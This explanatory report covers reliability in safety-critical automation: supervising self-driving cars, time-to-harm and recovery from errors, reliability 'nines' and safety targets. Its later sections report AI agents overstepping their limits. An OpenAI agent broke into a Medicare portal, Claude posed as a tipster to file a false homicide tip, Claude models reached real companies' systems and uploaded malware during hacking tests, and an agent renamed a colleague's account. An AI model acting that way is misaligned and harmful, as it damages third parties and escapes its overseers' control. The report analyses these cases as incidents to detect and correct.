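# Reliability of AI in Safety-Critical Automation: Self-Driving Cars, Rare Errors and Human Supervisors

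## What safety-critical automation is and who watches it

Automation is safety-critical when its mistakes can injure or kill people. Examples include the software that drives a robotaxi, an airliner's autopilot, and the controller in an automated insulin pump, which uses readings of a diabetic patient's blood sugar to adjust the dose without waiting for approval.

In *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, an opinion article in Scientific American, the transportation engineer Steven Shladover argues that driving software has to be far more dependable than a language model. A language model arranges words into sentences, while driving software puts its passengers and everyone else on the road at risk. The comparison is a little dated, because agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input) now act as well as write. From US traffic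 statistics, Shladover estimates that there is about one fatal crash in every 3.6 million hours of driving and one injury crash in every 61,000 hours, or about seven years of driving day and night. A car that made one serious mistake per year of continuous driving would probably seem flawless to someone who rode in it for a month, but if each mistake injured someone, its injury crash rate would be about seven times that of human drivers.

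Companies that run such systems therefore often appoint a supervisor, a person whose job is to watch the automation and step in when it fails. How much a supervisor can do depends on the kind of mistake.

### Errors, dangerous failures and harm

On November 5, 2026, three driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. A Waymo spokesperson said there were no injuries or collisions (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

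The cars made an error when they drove into the closure. An error is a dangerous failure if it will cause harm, meaning injury or damage, unless someone or something corrects it. If the lane ahead is empty, driving into the closure is only an error. If a road worker is in the lane, the same error is a dangerous failure, and the worker's safety depends on whether the car brakes or the worker jumps clear in time. The time to harm is the interval between the error and the first injury or damage, and any correction has to finish within it.

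An error can pass without harm because nothing was in the way or because somebody corrected it. The day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. In video of the encounter, a patrol officer cuts across the car's path to make it brake. That officer appears to have corrected the error from outside the car, though nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

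On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways without waiting for an injury, finding that their operation there posed "an imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo pointed to its crash record, which by its own figures is far better than that of human drivers. The DMV was concerned that the errors kept recurring. Waymo had already reported more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones in June, and its fixes had not stopped them. The DMV seems right to treat a run of harmless errors as a hazard, because the software would make the same mistake with someone standing in the road.

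### What the levels ask of a person

The standard terms for how a car and a human divide the driving come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. The taxonomy defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation that works wherever a person could drive). Levels 2, 3 and 4 are the ones that matter for supervision.

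| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Acting when the system cannot continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | System | Person, with limited help from the system | Person |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when asked |
| 4 | System | System | System |

At Level 2 a person must watch constantly. The car can follow its lane and keep its distance, but it cannot recognize some events, and the person has to notice those unaided. The vehicle-safety specialist Phil Koopman stresses in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the car is not required to give any warning.

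At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must take over when asked. SAE compares this person to someone who hears a telephone ring without having listened for it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. The person must also react to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tire, even without a request. Someone might be able to meet these requirements while reading a book, but not while sleeping.

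Within set conditions, a Level 4 car needs no human driver. If it cannot continue, it brings itself to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in a safe place. Someone in the driver's seat counts as a passenger. The car may still ask that passenger to drive, for instance when the freeway ends, and this can look like a Level 3 request. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, explains that a person must respond to a Level 3 request for safety, but needs to respond to a Level 4 request only if they want to reach their destination.

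The "set conditions" are the roads, weather and other circumstances in which the system's makers designed it to work, known as its operational design domain. One of SAE's examples is a system for slow traffic on freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. A system's level means little without its domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, because nothing unexpected can get in front of them. A Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

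Either the driver or the system must also notice when the car leaves its domain. Under SAE's definitions, Level 3 and Level 4 systems do this themselves. At Level 2, the driver may have to do it, and Koopman attributes many severe crashes to people who left a Level 2 feature on outside its domain. He doubts that drivers can do this well. For example, a driver can't easily tell when lane markings have become too faded for a camera that relies on them.

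The manufacturer assigns the level to express what it intends, and SAE states that no complete test could establish it. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still, by definition, the person expected to take over. An assessor can learn from the level who is supposed to act, but has to find out separately whether that person will. The level also matters legally because many US state laws on autonomous vehicles cover only Levels 3 to 5. A company can avoid these laws by declaring that a human is responsible and that its car is therefore Level 2, which Koopman calls the "Level 2 Loophole".

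### Four human roles

The owner of a Level 2 car is the least prepared of the supervisors. Nobody pays owners to watch, and their only training may be what they picked up when they bought the car. In a hypothetical example from Koopman, a car stops at only half the stop signs, so its owner stays ready to brake at all of them. The owner of a car that has stopped at 999 in a row will have quit checking long ago, and will hardly be ready when it drives through the next one. This reduced checking of a system that has so far worked well is called automation complacency. Koopman's underlying claim is based on research going back to about 1950, which found that even trained operators pay poor attention to boring tasks.

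A safety driver in a test car sits in the same seat and does much the same thing, as a paid job. The difference is the car's purpose. SAE classes a car that its maker intends for Level 4 as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it, and Koopman points out that an observer would struggle to tell it from a Level 2 car. Companies intend to remove the safety driver eventually. Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro began testing their robotaxi in December 2025 with an operator on board. By November 24, 2026, they were testing it on public roads south of San Francisco with the driver's seat empty, as De Boer reported in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Hit Bay Area Roads Without a Safety Driver* (2026). Uber had abandoned an earlier program after a fatal crash in Arizona and a trade secrets lawsuit, as Maxwell recalled in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (2026).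 Companies can also bring safety drivers back. Since the California order, Waymo has tested on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

A monitor in a robotaxi is a company employee who rides along while the car carries members of the public, watches for problems and may intervene. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, each car had a monitor inside, so Electrek (2026) described the service as Level 2. Early in 2026 Tesla began offering rides there with no monitor in the car. Observers saw a second car following on at least one of these rides, and some claimed that the monitors had simply moved into it, though BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* noted that nobody had officially confirmed the second car's purpose. In April Electrek still maintained that many of Tesla's "unsupervised" rides were supervised from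 outside the vehicle.

A remote assistant advises a driverless car from a distance when the car requests help. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car still does all the driving. If the person steered or braked from afar, SAE would call that remote driving, which is a different job with much tighter timing demands. Remote assistance starts only when the car detects that it is in difficulty, so it is much less useful against rare errors that the software doesn't detect. If the software wrongly classes a closed lane as open, for example, nothing prompts the car to request help.

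### Services with and without a person on board in late 2026

Waymo runs the largest driverless ride service in the United States. It covers 15 metropolitan areas but has stayed off freeways since the November order. In California alone, it gave about 1.53 million driverless rides in September, according to data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Amazon's Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August, when its San Francisco rides were still free. Its vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox to begin paid rides following first-of-its-kind regulatory approval* (2026), so a rider who saw danger could not take over.

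Tesla runs its service both with and without human drivers. According to *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026), from the enthusiast site Teslarati, its Model Y robotaxis run in eight cities, and its two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, carries the public in Austin and Dallas. In the San Francisco Bay Area, however, every Tesla in the service has a human driver. Newsmax's *Tesla Yet to Advance California Robotaxi Permits* (2026) described the Bay Area operation as a chauffeur service whose drivers use the company's "Full Self-Driving" driver-assistance software. The Uber, Lucid and Nuro cars drive with no one in the front seats but do not yet take public passengers.

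### Bainbridge's argument

Relying on a person to catch automation's failures was a known problem long before robotaxis. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who try to eliminate the unreliable human operator still leave that operator the tasks they cannot automate, which tend to be the rare, hard cases. Automation also takes away the practice that would prepare operators for these cases. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may no longer be skilled at manual control, yet has to take over when something is wrong and the process needs more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get this feel, but an alarm leaves no time for that. Monitoring is also difficult in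 itself. Citing vigilance experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Psychologists have since described a low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets become rare. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

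Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies, many of them of industrial process control, and her paper doesn't estimate how often a person supervising a car would fail. Koopman still bases his account of Level 2 driving on her argument, and *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persist.

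She thought people could still be useful as a backup, but what they can do depends on how fast the process moves and whether it can safely stop. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, she wanted it to happen automatically. An aircraft in flight can't just shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilize it. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Anyone who has to approve a driving system must similarly decide whether it can act alone and, if not, whether a person can supply what it lacks.

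## Working out whether an error can be caught and undone in time

It is safer to judge the harm a mistake could do separately for each action than by whether a system drives, codes or handles invoices. Shladover's contrast between cars and language models suggests that driving software needs to make far fewer mistakes than office software, but agents can change databases, send payments and submit forms, so their mistakes can also do serious harm.

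### Questions to ask about an action

An assessor can ask the same questions about any action, whether the system is steering, merging code or paying a supplier. How much time passes between the error and the first harm? Can a person or a checking program detect the error? Can somebody reverse it, and how much harm results if nobody does? How many copies of the system would make the same error at the same time?

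The answers about time combine into a condition. An error is recoverable only if

*time to detect + time to decide + time to correct < time to harm*

The condition fails if any one term on the left is too long. A correction that takes a minute is useless if nobody notices the error for a month, and an error that never shows has, in effect, an infinite detection time. Correction time can also be infinite. For example, if a stranger reads someone's medical record, nobody can make the stranger forget it.

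The condition only covers the first harm, which may be trivial, so the assessor also needs to know how much harm the error could do in total. A shop can tolerate a few customers seeing an error page. Running more copies of a system multiplies the harm, and it can also remove the warning that an early failure would give. If a thousand copies of an agent run into the same awkward case one at a time over a month, the first failure may alert somebody in time to protect the other 999, but it can't if they all run into it in the minute after an update.

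### A car at 65 miles per hour

Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph when its software misreads a lane marking and steers gently toward a truck in the next lane, closing a one-metre gap at half a metre per second. The time to harm is two seconds, during which the car travels about 58 metres. Before then, somebody has to notice the drift, decide that it is a mistake and turn the wheel, but the drift at first looks much like ordinary wandering within the lane. A driver who has stopped watching may need more than two seconds just to look up and understand the scene.

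Braking is easier to work out in distance than in time, because slowing down also delays the collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph and its software fails to recognize a stopped vehicle 118 metres ahead. The distance the car needs to stop is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. With hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 60 metres. A person therefore has two seconds to notice and decide, while the car covers the other 58 metres. Someone who takes three seconds will hit the stopped vehicle at about 45 mph. At 30 mph, the same person would have almost eight seconds to react from the same distance.

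Correcting an error can itself cause harm. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineer and former safety adviser at the US highway safety agency, describes a crash in June 2022. A driverless car from the company Cruise was turning left between two cars when its software wrongly predicted that an oncoming car was about to turn. The Cruise car braked to a stop, which is the closest a car can come to undoing an error, but this left it in the middle of the intersection, in the oncoming car's path. The oncoming car hit it, and the crash injured passengers in both.

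### A faulty code change

Programmers have spent decades making their errors easier to undo. They keep code under version control, which stores every earlier version and lets a change wait as a proposal until somebody merges it. They can also confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions should not affect customers or outside systems.

Suppose an agent writes a change that makes an online shop's checkout page crash for some customers (the times here are illustrative). Automated tests run for ten minutes. If one fails, no customer sees the change. If they all pass, the company starts a staged release, giving the new version to 1% of customers for an hour. An alarm goes off after fifteen minutes. An engineer takes ten minutes to decide that the new version caused the crashes, and a rollback, which switches everyone to the previous version, takes another five.

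The error would have harmed 99% of customers after an hour, but the company corrected it in thirty minutes. The other 1% had an unreliable checkout for up to thirty minutes. The company had accepted this risk in advance so that it could find out whether there was an error.

All of these safeguards delay harm, which gives people time to notice an error, but they are much less useful if nobody does. Version control delays harm until somebody merges the change, and a sandbox delays it until the work leaves the sandbox. A staged release delays it for most customers. Backups, which are separate copies of a company's data, can't prevent an outage, but they postpone permanent loss until the last good copy expires.

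Now suppose the change miscalculates the discount on one order in 500 without crashing anything. This is a silent defect, an error in finished work that passes the available checks and gives no visible sign. If the shop takes a million orders a day, the 1% of customers in the staged release place about 400 orders in the hour, and on average fewer than one of those is wrong, so probably nobody will notice a problem. The company then releases the change to everyone and gets 2,000 orders wrong every day until a customer or an accountant complains, even though the rollback would still take only five minutes.

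A change that exposes customers' home addresses is worse. A rollback closes the hole, but whoever copied the addresses still has them.

### Deleted data and sent payments

Suppose an agent that is tidying a database deletes the live customer table at 5 p.m. The first customer request fails within seconds, so the error does harm before anyone can act. The company made its last backup at 2 a.m. and needs three hours to restore it, so the table is back by about 8 p.m. but is missing fifteen hours of records, unless the company also kept a running log of changes. The company would notice this deletion quickly, but it might not notice if the agent deleted old records that nobody consults. If it keeps backups for 30 days, it can recover those records only if an employee finds the gap within that time.

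Whether a mistaken payment can be caught and undone in time depends even more on the arrangements around it. Suppose an agent sends $40,000 to the wrong account. If the transfer goes through immediately, the time to harm is a few seconds, and getting the money back depends on the banks and the recipient. If the company instead holds large payments until the next morning, the agent's error rate is the same, but the time to harm is a night and the company can correct the error by cancelling the queued payment.

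A company that tries to undo an agent's mistake by restoring the agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state, can cause new errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work showing that a restored agent can repeat actions it had already carried out, including payments. Conventional software guards against this by attaching a key to each request, so that the receiving system can recognize a duplicate. But an agent's model writes the request afresh, possibly in a different form, so a key derived from the original request may not match the new one.

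Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to see whether returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to recover. It would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have made the same mistake. Claude made these judgments from transcripts, following a written protocol, and nobody reran the agents to check them. The tasks were mostly question answering in sandboxes, so the sample contains almost no actions with outside effects.

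The paper takes an example from an existing benchmark, in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would leave the account with the wrong name. To undo the error, somebody would have to know that the agent had changed the company's user directory, but according to the paper, agent frameworks often don't record which outside effects have already happened.

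### Why a good demonstration is weak evidence

The harm done by uncorrected failures also helps explain why self-driving cars took so long to arrive. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, about the delay. Karpathy remembered a perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014, which convinced him that the product was close. He now thinks there is a wide gap between a demonstration and a product when failure does serious harm. He called the work in between a "march of nines", in which each step, from 90% to 99% reliability, then to 99.9% and so on, takes about the same effort. He guessed that his team had added two or three nines in five years.

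A demonstration can't establish very high reliability. A car that fails on one ride in a hundred will complete ten rides without a fault about nine times out of ten. A company can still release such a system and improve it in use if someone can catch and undo its failures. Otherwise, most of the improvement has to come before release.

Karpathy put production software in the same class as driving, but exempted "vibe coding", in which someone casually has a model write a low-stakes program. A mistake in code that a business depends on can open a security hole and leak millions of people's Social Security numbers, and he thought the possible damage was almost unbounded. Patel suggested that human drivers make a mistake about once every seven years, and said that a coding agent with the same error rate per unit of work would make one much sooner because it writes code constantly. Karpathy agreed,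 and added that general software engineering is much broader than driving.

Yet he also granted that "bits are a million times easier" to work with than anything physical. Both claims seem right, but for different errors. Software is easy to change, so engineers can fix a crashed checkout page in minutes. But data is also easy to copy, so a leak of personal data can spread without limit.

Another explanation for the gap, from 2022, is that AI benchmarks measured average performance, while driving requires a system to match people in the worst cases. US roads have about one death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal decision in ten billion. The best models read about 99.9% of handwritten digits correctly on a standard test, but its 10,000 images were too few to measure much higher reliability. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization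 working on worst cases, had reached about 99.997% with a text generator, or one failure in about 33,000. By this estimate, human drivers were about 300,000 times as reliable as the text generator.

Both arguments are now dated. In 2022 driverless cars were still not in large-scale use, and in October 2025 Karpathy could call their deployment "pretty minimal". By September 2026 Waymo was giving well over a million driverless rides a month in California alone. Karpathy said in the same interview that agents "just don't work" as substitutes for an employee, and would need about a decade. Agents have quickly become more capable since then. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government server without being asked to and without help, which took real skill.

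However, capability and reliability are different measurements. Agents' capability is commonly measured by the length of task they complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human. Wang and colleagues cite research in which this length doubled about every seven months from 2019. An agent that succeeds half the time is still short of 90% reliability, the "first nine", however long the task.

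### How roads absorb errors

The figure of one fatal decision in ten billion is also misleading. It relies on a guess of 100 decisions per mile and, more importantly, leaves out every bad decision that killed nobody. If drivers made a careless mistake once every 100 miles, they would make a million mistakes for each death. The rate of harm is the rate of errors multiplied by the share that nothing stops from causing harm, and on the road that share is tiny.

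Lane width, the gap to the car in front and the reactions of other drivers keep most other errors from causing a crash. The Waymo cars that entered the closed freeway near Burlingame hit nothing. A car that takes a wrong turn in a quiet suburb loses two minutes. Like programmers, road engineers and cautious drivers lengthen the time between an error and any harm, in their case with wide shoulders, lower speeds and longer following distances.

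Driving therefore tolerates errors better than the usual contrast suggests, but the room for correction varies by task. Treating every driving error as potentially fatal would set too strict a standard for a car's choice of route, and might leave too little attention for the few maneuvers with almost no room for correction, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic. This tolerance can also hide faults, because an error that does no harm may not produce a crash report that would prompt someone to fix the software.

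An automated system can also have evidence of an error and fail to use it. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cummings's IEEE Spectrum article, the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, had detected the bus correctly, but the software rejected that reading and used an estimate that assumed a bus of normal dimensions.

Similarly, in 68 of the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. The errors also tended to enter early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In principle, that leaves plenty of time to detect them, while a car that has misjudged a bus has almost none.

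### Agents' errors that people found late

Agents' errors are harder to recover from than the contrast suggests when their work reaches systems that somebody else owns. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one case, drawing partly on emails that the Australian government released. Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

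OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10 it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Agency staff found the email the next afternoon, 84 days after the breach, and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

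OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Albanese later called the direct implications minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Both descriptions are reasonable. If the agent had copied patient records, it would have done so by early morning on June 19, and nothing anyone did in the following 84 days could have reversed it.

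The government now plans penalties for AI companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". The penalties could shorten the four weeks or more between OpenAI documenting the breach and sending its email, but they would do much less to shorten the period of up to 54 days before OpenAI documented it.

In the second case, Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Posing as someone who might know something about a case, the model submitted a tip on July 18, 2026, to a police site that collects information about unsolved murders. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reported that Anthropic discovered this on September 28, 72 days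 later, and only then stopped the testing process. Anthropic told the police on October 7.

No detective saw the tip, because the site had flagged it as spam. The spam filter kept the agent's error from doing harm, just as an empty lane can keep a car's error from causing a crash. Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this kind of case had minimal real-world impact. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", in a statement quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). A more convincing tip might have sent investigators after an innocent person during those 72 days.

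Anthropic has also had a sandbox fail. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models got into outside organizations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on the open internet. Everyone involved in the tests presumably thought the time to harm was unlimited, since a simulated attack can't hurt anyone, but nothing prevented the model's actions from affecting real companies.

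Two of the first three companies did not notice the incidents, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). The fourth incident happened in January 2026 but was discovered only in August, because Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. All four incidents happened in tests from the same outside partner, so they were less independent than they might look. In one case, Android Authority reported, a model uploaded malware that 15 systems downloaded and ran before it was removed. Removing the uploaded file would not by itself have cleaned those systems.

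None of these incidents seems to have done great damage, and all came from AI companies' own testing or internal use, sometimes without the safeguards of a public product. They are therefore poor evidence of how often agents cause lasting harm. They are more useful for judging how quickly errors are detected, because the companies took weeks or months to find what their agents had done, despite having complete transcripts and every reason to look. A business with patchier records of its agents' work has little reason to assume it would do better.

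### Tolerance belongs to the action

The table applies the questions to driving, coding and business actions, with the illustrative figures used above.

| Action | Time to harm | Does the error show? | Can anyone reverse it? | Cost if nobody corrects it | Copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving: drift toward a truck at 65 mph | 2 seconds | Yes, but late | No | Injury or death | Any car with the same software |
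| Driving: wrong turn on a quiet street | Usually no harm | Yes | Yes, by another route | A few minutes | Any car with the same software |
| Coding: change that crashes a page, in a staged release | 1 hour for most customers | Yes, through an alarm | Yes, in minutes | Lost sales | 1% of customers at first |
| Coding: change that exposes addresses | Until a stranger finds them | Often not | Not once somebody has copied them | Loss of privacy | Every server that runs the change |
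| Business: deletion of live data, with a daily backup | Seconds | Yes | Mostly, in hours | An outage and lost records | Any agent with the same access |
| Business: payment that leaves immediately | Seconds | Perhaps not until someone checks the accounts | Only with outside help | Up to the full sum | Any agent that pays invoices |
| Business: payment that waits overnight | Until morning | Yes, if somebody checks the queue | Yes | Up to the full sum | Every payment in the queue |

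How easily an error can be caught and undone varies as much within an industry as between industries. A wrong turn on a quiet street can usually be corrected afterwards, as can a crashed web page, but a drift toward a truck has to be caught within moments. An immediate payment also leaves little time to catch a mistake, while the same payment in an overnight queue can still be stopped. Tolerance for error depends on the action and its circumstances, so a company that calls its agent "low-risk" because it works in an office hasn't examined what the agent can do.

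In practice, this means setting permissions separately for each kind of action. A company might let an agent edit code freely in a sandbox that somebody has checked, hold its payments overnight, and refuse it any access to backups, since an agent that can delete both the data and the backups can make the loss permanent. A hold helps only if the reviewer finds the errors.

A car's designers have less freedom, because a lane change can't wait for overnight review. They can gain a few seconds for catching an error by lowering the speed, lengthening the following distance or keeping the car off certain roads. Some errors will still do irreversible harm within a second or two. If neither a person nor a backup system can act that fast, the only protection left is software that very rarely makes those errors.

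## Setting a reliability target and testing against it

Some errors do harm before anyone can correct them, so an assessor has to decide how rare those errors must be and then test whether the system meets that target. For a self-driving car, this can take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

### Nines need a unit

Karpathy measured progress in "nines" (three nines are 99.9%), but a number of nines is meaningful only if we know whether it applies to a mile, a trip or a decision.

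American roads, for example, had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organization RAND. That makes driving 99.9999989% reliable per mile, or nearly eight nines. The table converts this rate into other units, using round distances and the earlier guess of 100 decisions per mile.

| Unit | Chance of a death | Reliability |
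| --- | --- | --- |
| One decision | 1 in 9 billion | About ten nines |
| One mile | 1 in 92 million | About eight nines |
| One trip of 10 miles | 1 in 9 million | About seven nines |
| One year (10,000 miles) | 1 in 9,200 | About four nines |
| Sixty years of driving | 1 in 150 | About two nines |

A company could truthfully claim any of these for a car exactly as deadly as the average human driver. The number of nines also depends on which event counts as a failure. Kalra and Paddock give 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so the same drivers have only about six nines per mile if the failure is an injury.

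In a large fleet, even a small risk per trip leads to regular failures. If 99.999% of Waymo's 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 had passed without a dangerous failure, about 15 rides would still have had one.

### How errors add up over a long task

The same thing happens inside a single task when an agent works through many steps. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, and errors are independent of each other, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without any error is

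*0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37*

or about 37%. With 99.99% per step it is about 90%, and with 99% it is about 1 in 23,000. For a 99% chance of an error-free run, the agent needs about five nines per step.

The same calculation also gives per-step reliability from the task success rate. An agent that completes a 1,000-step task half the time has a little over three nines of reliability per step, or about 99.93%. Quoting only the per-step figure can make the agent sound reliable even though its users see half their tasks fail.

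Real errors are often not independent. An agent might misread its instructions on one task in 1,000 and get every step of that task wrong, but make no mistakes on the other 999. It would then be right on 99.9% of steps and also finish 99.9% of its tasks without an error. Measuring success on whole tasks is therefore safer than calculating it from accuracy per step. An agent can also correct some of its own errors. If an agent with independent errors and 99.9% accuracy per step corrects nine in ten of them, its effective accuracy rises to 99.99%, and its chance of finishing a 1,000-step task with no errors left rises from 37% to 90%.

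A reliability target is usually most useful when it is set in the unit in which somebody suffers the harm. If a company makes 200,000 payments a year and can tolerate two bad ones, it needs an error rate of at most 1 in 100,000 payments after its checks. For cars the usual unit is the mile, and most people base the acceptable rate on that of human drivers.

### Which driver to beat

In 2017 a German government ethics commission wrote that licensing automated driving was justifiable only if it promised less harm than human driving. That standard does not specify which human drivers to compare the car with.

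Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, to measure the cars' effect on the status quo. In other research it uses a stricter model, an unimpaired driver with "eyes on the conflict". It can't easily turn that model into a crash rate, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

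The blog Driverless Future argues that the average human driver is the wrong standard. A driverless car never drinks or gets tired, so if it crashed as often as the average person, it would have to be making some other kind of grave error much more often than people do. The blog doubts that any society would forgive that.

A rough calculation shows how much is at stake. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If those shares are complete and never overlap, 46.5% of fatal crashes involve none of the three. Impaired and distracted people also account for some of the miles, so the sober, attentive driver's rate would be perhaps half the average, or somewhat more. For a car that is 10% safer than average, the choice of driver therefore decides whether it passes. A car that is 80% safer passes either way. (The shares are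 for fatal crashes, and for injuries they could be quite different.)

Other features of the comparison can matter more than sobriety. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a new self-driving car with the latest safety equipment, driving on empty city streets in fair weather. Its makers compare it with an average driver in a 12-year-old car who also faces snow, twilight and dangerous country roads. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

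Researchers also disagree about how much better than a human driver the car should be. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study in which people would tolerate a car four or five times as safe as a human driver, but considered the risk broadly acceptable only if the car was a hundred times as safe. A 2017 RAND report, which Kalra co-wrote, popularized the view that a car 10% better than human drivers should go on the road, because more people would die while waiting for a better one. These are answers to different questions, because the level of safety the public will tolerate may not be the one that saves the most lives.

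The average driver seems the right comparison for predicting whether injuries will go up or down, at least if self-driving cars replace a cross-section of today's driving. But a robotaxi mostly replaces a taxi or ride-hailing driver, who is at work and presumably sober. Waymo has looked for crash rates for these drivers and says no suitable public data exist. The attentive driver is a better standard for judging whether a particular maneuver was careless.

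### Why a lower average may not be enough

Koopman and Widen accept that an automated car should do less harm overall than human drivers, but they don't think that is enough. In one of their hypothetical cases, total deaths fall by half, but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They call this risk transfer, because a group that was relatively safe now bears more of the danger. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, and every remaining death happens because an automated car rolled through a stop sign. A court would not excuse a human driver for that because of a good record, and they see no reason to treat a computer differently.

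An average can also hide a harmful component. Suppose a manufacturer adds automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, and a self-driving feature, which causes some. The car may still be safer than older cars, even though its owner would be safer with the self-driving feature off. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite a 2023 analysis which estimated that, after adjustment, early adopters of one automation feature had 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, although their cars still did much better than the average American car.

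Their last worry is that many cars could fail together. A faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could affect hundreds of automated cars at once, whereas human drivers don't all become worse at the same time. A good average safety record over past miles may be of little use in predicting such failures.

The obvious reply is that halving deaths is worth a great deal, whoever the remaining victims are. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025) presents two sides of this dispute. A neurosurgeon writing in the New York Times called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" and compared them to a drug so effective that researchers end the trial early. A writer with a forthcoming book on automated driving answered that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. That answer seems to misunderstand drug trials. Patients die in many trials, and the relevant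 question is whether more of them die with the drug than without it.

Koopman and Widen's cases are harder to dismiss, because most of them involve a fixable fault. If a car rolls through stop signs, the manufacturer can make it stop at them, so society doesn't have to choose between accepting the fault and going back to human drivers. An assessor can therefore insist on a lower average and look separately at pedestrians, children, road workers and traffic violations. The drawback is that each group has fewer crashes than the whole population, so it takes more miles to learn anything about it.

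### The rule of three

Suppose a car has driven *n* miles without a death. If its true rate is *p* deaths per mile, the chance of a record that clean is

*(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)*

The approximation is very close when *p* is small. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

*e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n*

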